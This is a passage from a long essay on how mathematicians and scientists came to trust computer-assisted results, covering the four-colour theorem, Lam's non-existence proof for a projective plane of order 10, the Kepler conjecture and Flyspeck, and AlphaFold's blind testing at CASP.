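The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who wrote a detailed history of the proof, treats these quarrels as part of a longer dispute over what counts as proof and how much of it machines can take over. His approach develops De Millo and colleagues' idea that belief in a theorem grows through a social process. Appel and Haken's proof went through such a process, even though nobody could read all of it. They sent preprints to everyone in the field. Then Haken toured the United States and Appel lectured in France and England, and by Wilson's account their audiences were convinced.

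Specialists in the problem were among the quickest to accept the proof. William Tutte, a leading graph theorist, had written two years earlier that this approach seemed very unlikely to work, but he greeted the proof with a poem in which Haken slays a sea monster. Allaire and his collaborator Edward Swart had tested configurations with their own programs, so they knew which kinds of error were possible in such a calculation. Mathematicians from other fields had less evidence to judge by, and they knew that almost a century of announced proofs had failed, so their caution in the summer of 1976 was reasonable. It became harder to justify once rivals had rerun the calculations, at least where the only objection was that a computer had done them.

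### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* that the proof had changed what mathematicians mean by the word. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof must be convincing, it must be possible to formalise it, and it must be surveyable, which means that human mathematicians can read through it and check it.
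2. Nobody has surveyed the reducibility calculations, and nobody could.
3. Mathematicians believe the calculations because they trust the computer and its program, and their evidence for this reliability is empirical.
4. The proof is therefore a traditional proof with a gap, which the results of "a well-thought-out experiment" fill.
5. Anyone who calls the result a theorem has accepted a new concept of proof, one that admits experiments.

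He also imagined a supercomputer reporting a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic, with a derivation too long for anyone to follow. He asked whether people would believe the result or decide that computers were not reliable enough after all.

Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied in 1980 that surveyability depends on the reader and comes in degrees. He argued that a proof that baffles students is still a proof, and that the same is true when it baffles professionals. Others pointed out that dividing a problem into cases is an old and respectable method, and that the four-colour proof merely has a great many cases. Swart (1980) maintained that mathematical truths are a priori, or knowable without experience, however people arrive at them. But he also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem, which seems to concede part of Tymoczko's point.

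Tymoczko was right that belief in the calculations rests on experience of how machines behave. Thomas, who helped to produce a later computer proof, admitted that he and his co-authors had not proved that their compiler was correct or their hardware infallible, and that readers had to take both on faith. But belief in a hand-checked proof also rests on experience of how careful people are. For eleven years, mathematicians who trusted their own reading of Kempe's proof had worse grounds for belief than the referees who reran Appel and Haken's calculations. The example about arithmetic doesn't show a difference between people and machines either, because most mathematicians would also reject a human author's thousand-page proof that arithmetic is contradictory.

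The loss of surveyability matters more for understanding. Reading through a proof may teach someone why the theorem holds, which a report that 1,482 tests succeeded cannot do.

The technique was also less new than Tymoczko suggested. De Mol (2012), in *Looking for Busy Beavers*, examines a proof that Tibor Radó and Shen Lin published in 1965. They used a computer to work out how many symbols a very small theoretical machine can print before it stops. People could not in practice have found or verified this proof unaided either, so it raised Tymoczko's problem fourteen years before he wrote about it. Few people cared about the question, and the proof remained little known.

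### Errors in the part done by hand

By the early 1980s there were rumours of a serious error. Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student, had set out to check the discharging argument for his master's thesis. He checked about 40 per cent of it in the year available and found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct. People also found a drawing error in one configuration and some misprints, but no one has found anything worse.

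Appel and Haken answered the rumours in a good-humoured article in 1986, conceding that few mathematicians had read the papers closely. A reader faced 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages with almost 2,500 further diagrams, and 400 pages on microfiche. Their 1989 book, *Every Planar Map is Four Colorable*, corrected all the known errors and printed the microfiche pages. Haken believed that the proof was very stable, since anyone could replace a faulty configuration with others. The record of quick repairs supports his view but does not establish that the hand analysis covered every case.

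That analysis worried Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas. They tried to verify the proof, gave up after a week and decided to find one of their own. Thomas wrote in 1998 that, as far as he knew, nobody had independently verified all of the supposedly hand-checkable part. Appel and Haken had reported that the referees checked the discharging from complete notes, but Mayer had done this with Appel beside him to answer questions. The error that took two weeks to repair was in the argument that people had carried out and checked by hand, although most of the critics had distrusted the computer.

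Robertson, Sanders and two colleagues took a year to produce the new proof, which they published in *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1997). It uses the same general method as the old one but needs only 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. They also gave the discharging to the computer, because they considered a machine more reliable than a person for long and complicated checking. A person can read any of the roughly 13,000 lines in that part of the argument, but Thomas said that he and his co-authors lacked the persistence to read them all. Two of his students each checked one part of the proof, and a student in another group wrote separate programs that confirmed both parts. Anyone could repeat the whole computation on an ordinary computer in a few hours. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians accepted this proof immediately. Since it was no more surveyable than the old one, the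 change was in how easily other people could test it and how used they were to computers.

Georges Gonthier then removed most of the remaining grounds for doubt. He wrote a formal proof of some 60,000 lines, based on Robertson and colleagues' approach, and the proof assistant Coq verified it. Wilson dates this to September 2004, others to 2005, and Gonthier's article about it appeared in 2008. To make the formal statement faithful, he first had to define "map" and "four-colourable" from axioms. Readers no longer have to trust the programs that Robertson's group wrote, only Coq's kernel and the system it runs on. In Tymoczko's terms this is still an experiment, but with much smaller and better-tested apparatus. In his talk *Proof Engineering, from the Four Colour to the Odd Order Theorem*, Gonthier described a shift in mathematics from craftsmanship towards engineering.

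### The theorem at fifty

Nobody now seriously doubts that four colours are enough, but the proofs have not been getting steadily shorter. Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) uses only configurations that are reducible by colour swaps alone, like Birkhoff's diamond. It needs 2,822 of them, or 2,832 according to Wilson.

*The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, March 2026) gives a new proof using 8,202 configurations, also reducible by swaps alone. Earlier proofs guaranteed only one reducible configuration in a map, so a program that used them to colour a map had to find one, simplify the map slightly and start again. Inoue and colleagues proved that the number of reducible configurations that do not touch each other in a large map grows in proportion to the map's size, so a program can deal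 with many at once. For a map of n countries, the work grows roughly as n log n, compared with n² for the 1997 method and n⁴ for Appel and Haken's.

The new configurations appear even in "flat" regions, where every country has exactly six neighbours. Previous proofs had ignored such regions, and mathematicians hope to apply what they have learned there to maps on other surfaces, such as a doughnut. This gain in understanding came from a proof that relies on computers more heavily than any before it. The programs had to cover more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods, which they sorted into groups.

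Nobody has yet checked the new proof formally. Inoue and colleagues explain that this would require a proof system with an accepted formal account of C++, the programming language they used for speed. They published their code and wrote the argument so that people could verify everything except the running of the programs. They also asked Google's AI model Gemini to check it, but warned that this "is no guarantee of correctness".

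According to Inoue and colleagues, every correct proof of the theorem so far has used a computer. People keep announcing proofs that do not, but specialists have not accepted a recent example, Ding's *A Constructive Proof of the Four-Color Theorem* (2025). No AI system seems to have found a readable proof either. The old method faces a known obstacle to producing one. In the 1960s Edward Moore drew a map with no reducible configuration whose ring has fewer than twelve countries, so every unavoidable set of reducible configurations must include one with a ring of at least twelve. A ring of twelve has 22,144 colourings. A proof that people could read would probably need a different idea.

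Carsten Thomassen, who co-wrote the 2026 proof, told Quanta Magazine that he would still like "a proof without the use of a computer."

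## Two computations too large for referees

Appel and Haken's referees could rerun the computer part of the four-colour proof with a program of their own. In 1988 Clement Lam and two colleagues at Concordia University in Montreal announced that a projective plane of order 10, a kind of finite geometry, does not exist. Their search had taken about two years on a supercomputer and five smaller machines, so no referee could check it in the same way. Mathematicians accepted the result with little argument, and nobody repeated the search for two decades. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal balls. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and gave up. Hales then organised a formal proof, which was finished in 2014.

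### A geometry with 111 points

A finite projective plane consists of points and lines, where a line is simply a list of points. Any two points lie together on exactly one line, and any two lines have exactly one point in common. The Fano plane has seven points, numbered 1 to 7, and seven lines:

124, 235, 346, 457, 156, 267, 137

For example, lines 124 and 235 share only point 2, and points 1 and 5 are together only on line 156. A plane of order n has n² + n + 1 points and the same number of lines, with n + 1 points on each line. The Fano plane therefore has order 2. A plane of order 10 would have 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line.

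Mathematicians have known since 1906 how to construct a plane whose order is any power of a prime number, including 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. A theorem of 1949 rules out order 6, because 6 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and is not the sum of two squares. The theorem does not rule out order 10, because 10 is 1² + 3². Bright (2026) says in a conference talk, *Can We Trust the Machine?*, that nobody knows of a theoretical reason why a plane of order 10 should be impossible.

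A plane can be written as a table with a row for each line and a column for each point, with a 1 where the point is on the line and a 0 elsewhere. For order 10 the table has 12,321 entries, far too many for a computer to try every way of filling it in. In 1970 Edward Assmus and H. F. Mattson found a way to narrow the search. They treated each row as a string of digits and added strings column by column, with the rule that 1 + 1 = 0. In the Fano plane, adding lines 124 and 235 gives:

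1101000 + 0110100 = 1011100

Strings that come from adding rows in this way, and the rows themselves, are codewords, and the weight of a codeword is the number of 1s in it. Assmus and Mattson showed that in any plane of order 10 the numbers of codewords of certain weights must satisfy the equation

w₁₉ = 141w₁₂ − 27w₁₅ + 7w₁₆ + 24,675

where w₁₂ is the number of codewords of weight 12, and so on. Computer searches in the 1970s and 1980s, several of them by Lam's group, showed that there could be none of weight 12, 15 or 16. A plane of order 10 would then have to contain exactly 24,675 codewords of weight 19. If a search could show that there were none of those either, the plane could not exist.

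### How Lam's group divided the search

In *The Non-Existence of Finite Projective Planes of Order 10*, Lam, Thiel and Swiercz (1989) started from the 19 points that such a codeword picks out. Six lines of the plane would have to contain five of these points each, 37 lines would contain three, and the other 68 would contain one. The six lines with five points can be arranged in 66 essentially different ways, and theoretical arguments eliminate 21 of them. For each of the remaining 45, a program listed every way of adding the 37 lines with three points. This produced 639,624 partly filled tables, which the group called A2s.

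The programs then tried to extend each A2 by filling in more columns in blocks of up to six, abandoning a branch when it broke the rules for a plane. Most of the work was in going from the second block to the third, which meant examining about 2 × 10¹⁴ cases. The programs could not complete the fifth block for any table.

Five VAX computers at Concordia handled the easier 37 of the 45 arrangements, using the equivalent of 800 days on one machine. A Cray-1A supercomputer at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton ran the other eight in its idle time, for an estimated 2,000 hours. The run ended on 11 November 1988. News of the result was already spreading when Lam learned that the program had failed on one A2 because a data structure was too small. His group settled that A2 by the end of the month, found a second failure of the same kind when they read the data tape, and finished in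 January 1989.

### Lam's own doubts

If the search had found a plane, anyone could have confirmed it by comparing 6,105 pairs of lines. *Computers in mathematical proofs* (Spencer, 1989), a summary of an item in *Scientific American*, reports that Lam had hoped to find a plane because it would be easy to check. A search that finds nothing leaves only the programs and their logs to inspect. Lam and his colleagues wrote that their results were experimental and that readers should not consider them a "proof" in the traditional sense.

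Lam was unusually frank about hardware errors. The Cray reportedly made an undetected error about once every thousand hours, often by randomly changing a digit in its memory, and such an error could delete a branch of the search unnoticed. In *Is This Really the End?*, part of a longer account of the search, Lam estimated that two or three errors had occurred, so that his proof was "almost guaranteed to contain several random errors". The group caught one by luck when Nick Patterson, who looked after the runs in Princeton, repeated the last thousand A2s after a breakdown there and got a different count for the final one.

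Lam nevertheless thought the conclusion was safe, because the search would have had many chances to find a plane of order 10 if one existed. Each of the plane's 24,675 codewords of weight 19 would lead to an A2. In the worst case they would all lead to the same one, and a random error would then have about one chance in half a million of affecting it. More probably they would lead to several, and errors would have to affect all of them for the search to miss the plane.

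This is a good argument about random faults, but it is much weaker for programming mistakes, which can affect many A2s in the same way. Lam's group took precautions against those too. They generated the 66 starting arrangements with two programs and checked them by hand. They also ran a slower, simpler program on a few A2s and compared the counts, and they predicted how often the main program should generate each A2. They found no discrepancy, kept careful logs and hoped someone else would verify the result.

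MathWorld lists the *New York Times* headline of 20 December 1988 as "Is a Math Proof a Proof If No One Can Check It?" Mathematicians seem to have been less troubled. Spencer reports that Ronald Graham of Bell Labs said nobody had flatly refused to accept the result, whereas some had refused to accept the four-colour proof. Haken suggested this was because many of the older objectors had retired. The result also agreed with what specialists expected. All the known planes have prime-power order, and earlier work had shown that a plane of order 10 could have no symmetry, which would have made it very odd.

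### Certificates

In a 2011 master's thesis at Carleton University in Ottawa, D. J. Roy repeated the search on ordinary desktop computers and also found no plane. The agreement between the two independent searches is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a program that wrongly skips part of a search will also report finding nothing.

In *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020) wanted a result that did not depend on trusting a search program. They translated the problem into Boolean logic, with a variable for each entry of the table, true for 1 and false for 0. For example, they expressed the rule that two lines cannot share two points by requiring at least one 0 among the four entries where any two rows cross any two columns. They then gave the conditions to a SAT solver, a general-purpose program that looks for values satisfying every condition. If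 no such values exist, the solver can write out a certificate, a list of steps that leads from the conditions to a contradiction.

A tiny example has two variables and four conditions:

p or q

p or not q

not p or q

not p or not q

The certificate needs only two steps. The first is "p", because if p were false, the first two conditions would require q to be both true and false. The second is the contradiction itself, because if p is true, the last two conditions also require q to be both true and false. A solver may explore millions of dead ends before it finds its steps, and its code may contain bugs. A much simpler program can check the steps regardless of how the solver found them, much as a kernel checks a formal proof.

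For Lam's problem, Bright and colleagues split the search into more than 312 million pieces. The solver took about 15,000 hours of processor time, and checking the certificates took another 33,000. The certificates occupy about 120 terabytes, too much for a person to read. The group had already produced certificates for the weaker cases in separate papers, including about a terabyte for *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020).

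The new search also found no plane, but its counts of A2s disagreed with Lam's in eight of the 45 arrangements. In seven, Lam's group had counted too many, which would have done no more than waste computing time if the extra ones were duplicates. In the eighth, they had counted 5,958 instead of 8,040, so the original search may have missed about 2,000 starting points. The group had run all eight on its own VAX machines, not on the Cray whose hardware had worried Lam. Roy's total matched neither Lam's nor the new one. Bright adds that the SAT solver found a partial plane with 51 columns, which Roy's search had appeared to rule out.

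Nobody can now say what went wrong, because the programs and data from both earlier searches are gone. Some of the errors probably would not have hidden a real plane, since, as Lam argued, it would likely have turned up from other starting points as well. But his group had taken more care than most programmers would, and the counts they published in 1989 still went uncorrected for three decades.

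Even with a certificate, readers must take some things on trust. Bright and colleagues relied on theorems about codewords that nobody has proved formally, and on scripts that translated the geometry into logic. The problem of fidelity arises here too, because if a script had added a condition that planes need not satisfy, the solver could have produced a valid certificate for the wrong problem.

### The Kepler conjecture

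In a booklet on snowflakes published in 1611, Johannes Kepler asserted that the tightest way to pack equal balls is the way grocers stack oranges. The balls then fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent. Infinitely many other arrangements are equally dense, because the layers can be shifted in different ways, but the conjecture is that none is denser. Carl Friedrich Gauss proved this for packings whose centres form a regular lattice, which left the harder problem of ruling out every irregular packing.

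Each ball can be given the region of space closer to its centre than to any other centre. Twelve balls can surround another so that its region is a regular dodecahedron, which is smaller than the region in the orange stack. The obvious approach, proving that no region can be smaller than in the stack, therefore fails. Such dodecahedra do not fit together to fill space, so a tight spot must be offset by looser ones nearby. Hales and Ferguson spent much of their effort designing a way to divide space that took account of this. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that he began trying out divisions around 1989.

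In their proof of the Kepler conjecture, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson reduced the infinite problem to a ball and its near neighbours. They recorded which neighbours were close to each other as a network drawn on a surface, and proved that the network of any counterexample would have to meet a list of conditions. A computer listed all the networks that met them, originally more than 5,000. They then had to show that no arrangement of balls in space could be a counterexample with one of these networks.

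For each network, the proof sets up a system of inequalities about distances and angles and shows that it has no solution. The systems are too complicated to solve directly, so the computer works with a simpler version. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example. Suppose that x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Write y for x², and keep only the fact that y must be at least 4. Now x + y must be at least 6 and at most 3, which is impossible. Dropping the exact relation between x and y leaves a linear problem, which computers solve quickly. If this looser problem has no solution, neither does the original. When it does have a solution, the program splits the problem into cases and tries again.

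The proof also needs around a thousand nonlinear inequalities in up to six variables. Hales and Ferguson used interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates bounds for a whole range of values at once, because testing sample points would prove nothing about the points in between. For example, suppose the claim is that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. The smallest x is 1 and the largest arctangent is about 1.11, so the difference is at least −0.11, which is too low a bound to prove the claim. Cutting the range in half is enough to prove it, because the same reasoning then gives at least 0.01 for x between 1 and 1.5, and at least 0.39 for x between 1.5 and 2. The programs handled harder cases with sharper bounds and many more cuts, and Hales and Ferguson wrote separate versions of the code so that they could compare them.

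### Twelve referees

In 1998 the editors of the *Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the most prestigious journal in the field, invited Hales to submit the proof, which consisted of 250 pages of text and more than three gigabytes of code and data. They had good reason to be careful, because Wu-Yi Hsiang of Berkeley had claimed a proof around 1990, and Hales had published counterexamples to it after a bitter dispute.

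*Welcome to the maths lab* (Rachel Thomas, 2004) reports how Robert MacPherson, one of the editors, described the refereeing. The journal already had a policy of accepting computer-assisted proofs if teams of referees checked the computer parts thoroughly, and it had handled several successfully. The editors hoped to build confidence in such proofs by verifying this one completely. They held a conference to start the process, and a panel of twelve began work in 1999. MacPherson said of the attempt, "We failed." After four years the chief referee, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that he was 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but that the panel could not certify it.

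MacPherson said that everywhere the referees looked, the proof was just as Hales had described, but there was too much of it. In a letter to Hales, reproduced on the National Academies website, he wrote that the referees had "run out of energy", and wondered whether they would have reached a definite answer if the manuscript had been clearer from the start. Rumours reached logicians before any formal announcement. In a July 2003 mailing-list post, *Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture*, Urquhart (2003) repeated a claim that the *Annals* had accepted the paper "with an asterisk" and a rumour that the referees had all given up.

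The 99 per cent was one expert's summary of his confidence, not a calculated figure. It was still remarkable to withhold certification at that level of confidence. A dozen specialists had studied Hales's proof for years, and many theorems that mathematicians treat as settled have had far less scrutiny. But most mathematicians already believed the conjecture, so a proof that was only very probably right added less than a proof usually does.

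In 2005 the *Annals* published the theoretical part of the proof. The full version, including the computer part, appeared in 2006 in a more specialised journal, *Discrete & Computational Geometry*, almost eight years after submission. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2010) reports that, according to that journal's editors, most of the reviewing took place in a seminar at Eötvös University over three years.

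The *Annals* also changed its policy. Under the new one, "the computer part may not be checked line-by-line", and referees examine the authors' methods for avoiding errors instead. MacPherson compared such computations to experiments, which referees accept if they meet certain standards and pass consistency checks. He hoped that others would prove the same theorems by different methods.

This policy was close to how Lam had described his own work fifteen years earlier, and it was realistic for a journal with a limited number of volunteers. But Lam's group used duplicate programs and consistency checks that would have easily satisfied the policy, and their counts were still wrong. The policy can work as well as it does in the laboratory sciences only if somebody repeats the computations, and nobody has much incentive to repeat most of them.

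### Flyspeck

Hales announced at a meeting in Baltimore in January 2003 that he would produce a formal proof. He named the project Flyspeck, a word containing the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler" in order. He later wrote that he had started it out of frustration, "in an effort to bypass the referees". It grew into a collaboration centred on Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi. The work was easy to divide because once the group agreed on the definitions and the statements of the lemmas, anyone could prove a lemma and the proof assistant would check it.

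The statement at the top had to be faithful and easy to read. Hales and colleagues took the balls to have radius 1 and represented a packing by the centres, any two of which must be at least 2 apart. Their formal statement is that for every packing there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of centres within distance r of the origin is at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

A sphere of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18, plus an error of c/r that approaches zero as the sphere grows. The statement does not mention volume, so readers do not have to check a formal definition of it.

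The underlying proof changed a great deal. Hales's revised text had grown to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal published a new way to divide space, which made the text much shorter but the calculations longer. Hales rebuilt the argument around it and adopted a way of representing networks from Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem. The final text was about 300 pages, while the number of networks to eliminate rose to 18,762.

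The nonlinear inequalities were the hardest part to formalise. The proof assistant, HOL Light, does not rely on the computer's built-in arithmetic, so it must derive even an addition from the axioms as a small theorem. Alexey Solovyev made this fast enough to be practical, and in July and August 2014 the group completed the proof by running the calculations on Microsoft's cloud computers for about 5,000 processor-hours. The proof had taken an estimated 20 years of human labour and was about half a million lines long.

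The Flyspeck group formalised a different proof from the one of 1998, so their work did not show that the 1998 proof was correct. They did correct hundreds of small errors in the original text and one significant error in its most technically difficult part, and they published the repair of that error in 2010. Cambridge University Press, which later published the formal proof, reports that the referees had checked many parts carefully and found no errors. The referees' general judgement was right, and the gap could be filled, but they were also right to refuse to certify every detail. The group also found a bug in the original program for listing networks. It had not affected the 1998 results, but it had caused an early draft of the new proof to omit two networks.

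Hales told *New Scientist* in August 2014 that the technology "cuts the mathematical referees out of the verification process". *Is the human referee becoming expendable in mathematics?* (2014), a philosopher's blog post, repeated the remark. The paper by Hales and colleagues is more careful. It acknowledges that someone must still inspect the definitions, look for unapproved axioms and audit the software, and that an auditor should allow for deliberate cheating as well as honest mistakes. Most of this work requires training in proof assistants more than expertise in geometry.

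The audit mattered because the proof was split between two systems. The classification of networks had been verified in another proof assistant, Isabelle, and the group translated the resulting theorem by hand into HOL Light, where it served as an assumption. Hales calls this translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". Mark Adams replayed the main part of the proof in a third system, HOL Zero. The Flyspeck team, the computer scientist Josef Urban and an anonymous referee also ran all the verifications. So the referee's job at the journal *Forum of Mathematics, Pi*, which published the paper in 2017, now included rerunning the proof.

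### Why the treatment differed

The *Canadian Journal of Mathematics* received Lam's paper in March 1989 and published it the same year. A specialist could see from its seven pages how the search was supposed to work, and the only serious doubt was whether the programs had carried it out. Hales's text and calculations depended on each other throughout, so a referee who trusted every program would still have had 250 difficult pages to read. Fame also mattered, since Kepler's problem was almost four centuries old and had recently been the subject of a false proof. The *Annals* had set out to certify the whole argument, whereas Lam had told his readers that he could not offer certainty.

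Mathematicians' reactions to the two computations did not reflect how reliable each one was. Lam's result met less resistance but had more undetected problems, partly because nobody was looking for them. Given the redundancy in the search, it was reasonable to believe in 1989 that there was no plane of order 10, but waiting 22 years to check the result was less reasonable, since Lam himself had written that it "desperately needs an independent verification".

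Flyspeck showed that a community could check such a result almost completely, but only with an amount of work that very few theorems would justify. Formal proofs now take far less work, and AI systems write ones longer than Flyspeck's in days, as Hales (2026) describes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Lam's theorem still has no complete formal proof. Bright said in an August 2026 talk that he hopes eventually to have the translation into logic verified in a system such as Lean.

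## Protein structures and the blind test

In November 2020 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, presented AlphaFold, a program that predicted the shapes of proteins. Most specialists accepted the result within a week, whereas twelve referees had spent four years on Hales and Ferguson's proof without certifying it. DeepMind had told the specialists little about how AlphaFold worked, but they could accept the result because their field had been running a blind test of such predictions since 1994.

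### The contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but measuring the shape takes expensive equipment and sometimes years of work. The order should in principle determine the shape, so people have tried since the 1970s to calculate the shape from the order.

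In the early 1990s several groups reported good predictions of protein structures, but their methods did not work when others needed them. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that some of these groups may have "predicted" structures they already knew. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others therefore set up CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which takes place every two years. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have measured but not yet published, or will soon measure. They release only the amino acid sequences, and contestants usually have three weeks to send predictions. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures, knowing each group only by a number.

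In the first round, in 1994, the predictions for the hardest proteins were essentially random. After the second, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Predictions improved for a few rounds, then hardly at all between about 2002 and 2016.

### Reading a score

CASP's main score, the global distance test (GDT), runs from 0 to 100. The assessors' software lays the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as it can and checks how far each amino acid is from its measured position, using one carbon atom in each as a marker. The score is the average of the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of that position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre).

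Suppose a protein has 250 amino acids, and a prediction puts 200 of them within 1 ångström, 230 within 2, 245 within 4 and 249 within 8. The percentages are 80, 92, 98 and 99.6, so the score is

(80 + 92 + 98 + 99.6) / 4 = 92.4.

Random predictions score around 20. A score of 50 means the overall shape is right, and 70 means most of the local arrangement is too. Measured structures also contain errors, so nobody expects a score of 100, and the organisers consider anything above 90 competitive with experiment.

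An average can still hide a serious mistake. In the example, one amino acid is more than 8 ångströms out of place, which hardly affects the score but could matter a great deal if a drug has to bind there. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competed in 2018, raised this problem in his blog post on that year's round, *AlphaFold @ CASP13*.

### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

The best methods relied on evidence from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one is often accompanied by a mutation in the other. A program can compare the sequences of related proteins from many species, find pairs that tend to change together, and infer that they are close. The first AlphaFold, entered in 2018, used a neural network to estimate the distances between pairs and then adjusted the chain to fit those estimates.

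AlphaFold won by an unusual margin. CASP scores each group by how many standard deviations its predictions are above the average for each protein, then ranks the groups by their totals. On the hardest proteins, AlphaFold's total was 52.8 and the next group's was 36.6, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. But AlphaFold produced the best model for only about a third of the proteins. AlQuraishi thought it had made about two rounds' worth of progress in one.

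He was candid about how academics, himself included, reacted to this. At first they feared that DeepMind had outsmarted them. They were relieved to find that its ideas were close to their own, and then mildly discounted the achievement by crediting it to Alphabet's money. DeepMind's name also helped its work get attention. Academic groups had made an equally large advance between 2014 and 2016 but got few headlines.

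DeepMind redesigned AlphaFold for 2020. A single network now went from the sequences to the finished structure, and DeepMind trained all its parts together to make the structure accurate. Its median score was 92.4. For the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the second-best models usually scored below 60. In the group ranking, AlphaFold had 244.0 and the next group, led by David Baker at the University of Washington, had 92.1. The ranking had stood at 52.8 to 36.6 two years earlier, when it did not count all the proteins. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, report that about two thirds of the 96 targets reached a score above 90, and that another group did better than AlphaFold on only four.

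The assessors saw these scores in the summer, when they knew the contestant only as group 427. One of them, Nick Grishin, said that the group was either close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow". Lupas, another assessor, proposed a test. For almost ten years, his laboratory had been unable to work out the structure of a receptor protein from X-ray data. An X-ray detector records how strong the scattered waves are but not how they line up with each other, and researchers need both to determine a structure. A good enough model of the protein can supply the missing information. With group 427's model, Lupas's laboratory solved the structure readily. The other groups' models were not accurate enough to use. Group 427 could not have obtained the structure beforehand because nobody had it.

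At the conference Moult declared the problem solved for single protein chains. AlQuraishi agreed in a second post, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, admitting he had not expected such scores before the late 2020s. He noticed that the researchers whose work AlphaFold had made partly obsolete were the most united in accepting it, and that opinions were more mixed in more distant fields. As with the four-colour proof, these rivals knew which mistakes to look for. The organisers had also measured the difficulty of the targets and found them harder than in the previous few rounds, which addressed AlQuraishi's question about whether 2020 was simply an easy year.

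*AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes three targets that laboratories had studied by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which infers a structure from signals between nearby atoms. For two of them, AlphaFold's model fitted the NMR data at least as well as the official structure did. In one case, researchers used the model to reanalyse the data and revised the official structure.

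### What became of the objections

Some scientists objected that predicting a protein's final shape does not explain how it folds. Lupas and colleagues dismissed as a matter of semantics the idea that a solution requires understanding, but agreed that how a protein reaches its shape remained unsolved. AlQuraishi thought that problem might take five years or a hundred to solve. The objection still holds for the folding process after AlphaFold's success. But it gives no reason to doubt a predicted structure, and CASP had only ever scored structures.

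Others pointed out that most proteins work in groups and many change shape. The organisers had already limited the claim to single proteins on the day of the announcement, when CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020) called complexes "a next frontier". In 2024, DeepMind made predicting complexes, including those with DNA and small molecules, the main purpose of AlphaFold 3. Changes in shape have been harder to predict. A 2025 review, *Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold*, reports that AlphaFold usually finds only the lowest-energy shape of a protein that has several. AlphaFold also sometimes makes proteins look too rigid, because it learned mostly from crystal structures.

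DeepMind could have avoided the complaint about secrecy more easily than the others. In 2018 its talks had given enough detail for other groups to reproduce the method. AlQuraishi found the 2020 talk "almost entirely devoid of detail" and warned that the company would lose goodwill as a result. DeepMind published a full description and the code in July 2021. The delay had kept people from using the method, but they still believed the result because CASP's assessors could score AlphaFold's answers without knowing how it produced them. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues, 2023) reports that no group stood out in the next round, in 2022, and that most of the best-scoring groups used AlphaFold 2 in some way.

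The dispute returned with AlphaFold 3. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code, and DeepMind offered a website that limited the number and kind of predictions people could make. Researchers protested in an open letter that they couldn't test the program properly or build on it. DeepMind released the code that November for non-commercial use. The critics had a stronger case than in 2020, because AlphaFold 3 had not been through a round of CASP when the paper appeared, and outsiders had to rely largely on DeepMind's own tests.

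### Checking predictions against experiments

AlphaFold gives a confidence score to each amino acid it places. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared its predictions directly with X-ray data, so they did not have to assume that someone else's finished model was correct. Many predictions matched the data very closely, but some with very high confidence scores were wrong in small details or in how large parts of the protein fitted together. The group concluded that predictions speed up experiments but cannot replace them. Its work also suggests that crystallographers can now solve a large share of new structures almost automatically by starting from an AlphaFold model. Lupas's laboratory used an AlphaFold model this way in 2020, according to the review *AlphaFold two years on*. The two main software packages for crystallography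 now include tools for this.

Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker, who received his half for designing new proteins. By 2026 biologists were using AlphaFold without defending the choice. *Assessing Zymoseptoria tritici Candidate Effectors in the Non‐Host Nicotiana benthamiana*, an October 2026 study of a wheat fungus, used AlphaFold 3 to predict the structures of 32 proteins. The researchers kept the highest-confidence model of each and searched databases for proteins of similar shape, steps they describe in an ordinary paragraph of the methods section.

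### Hurricane forecasts

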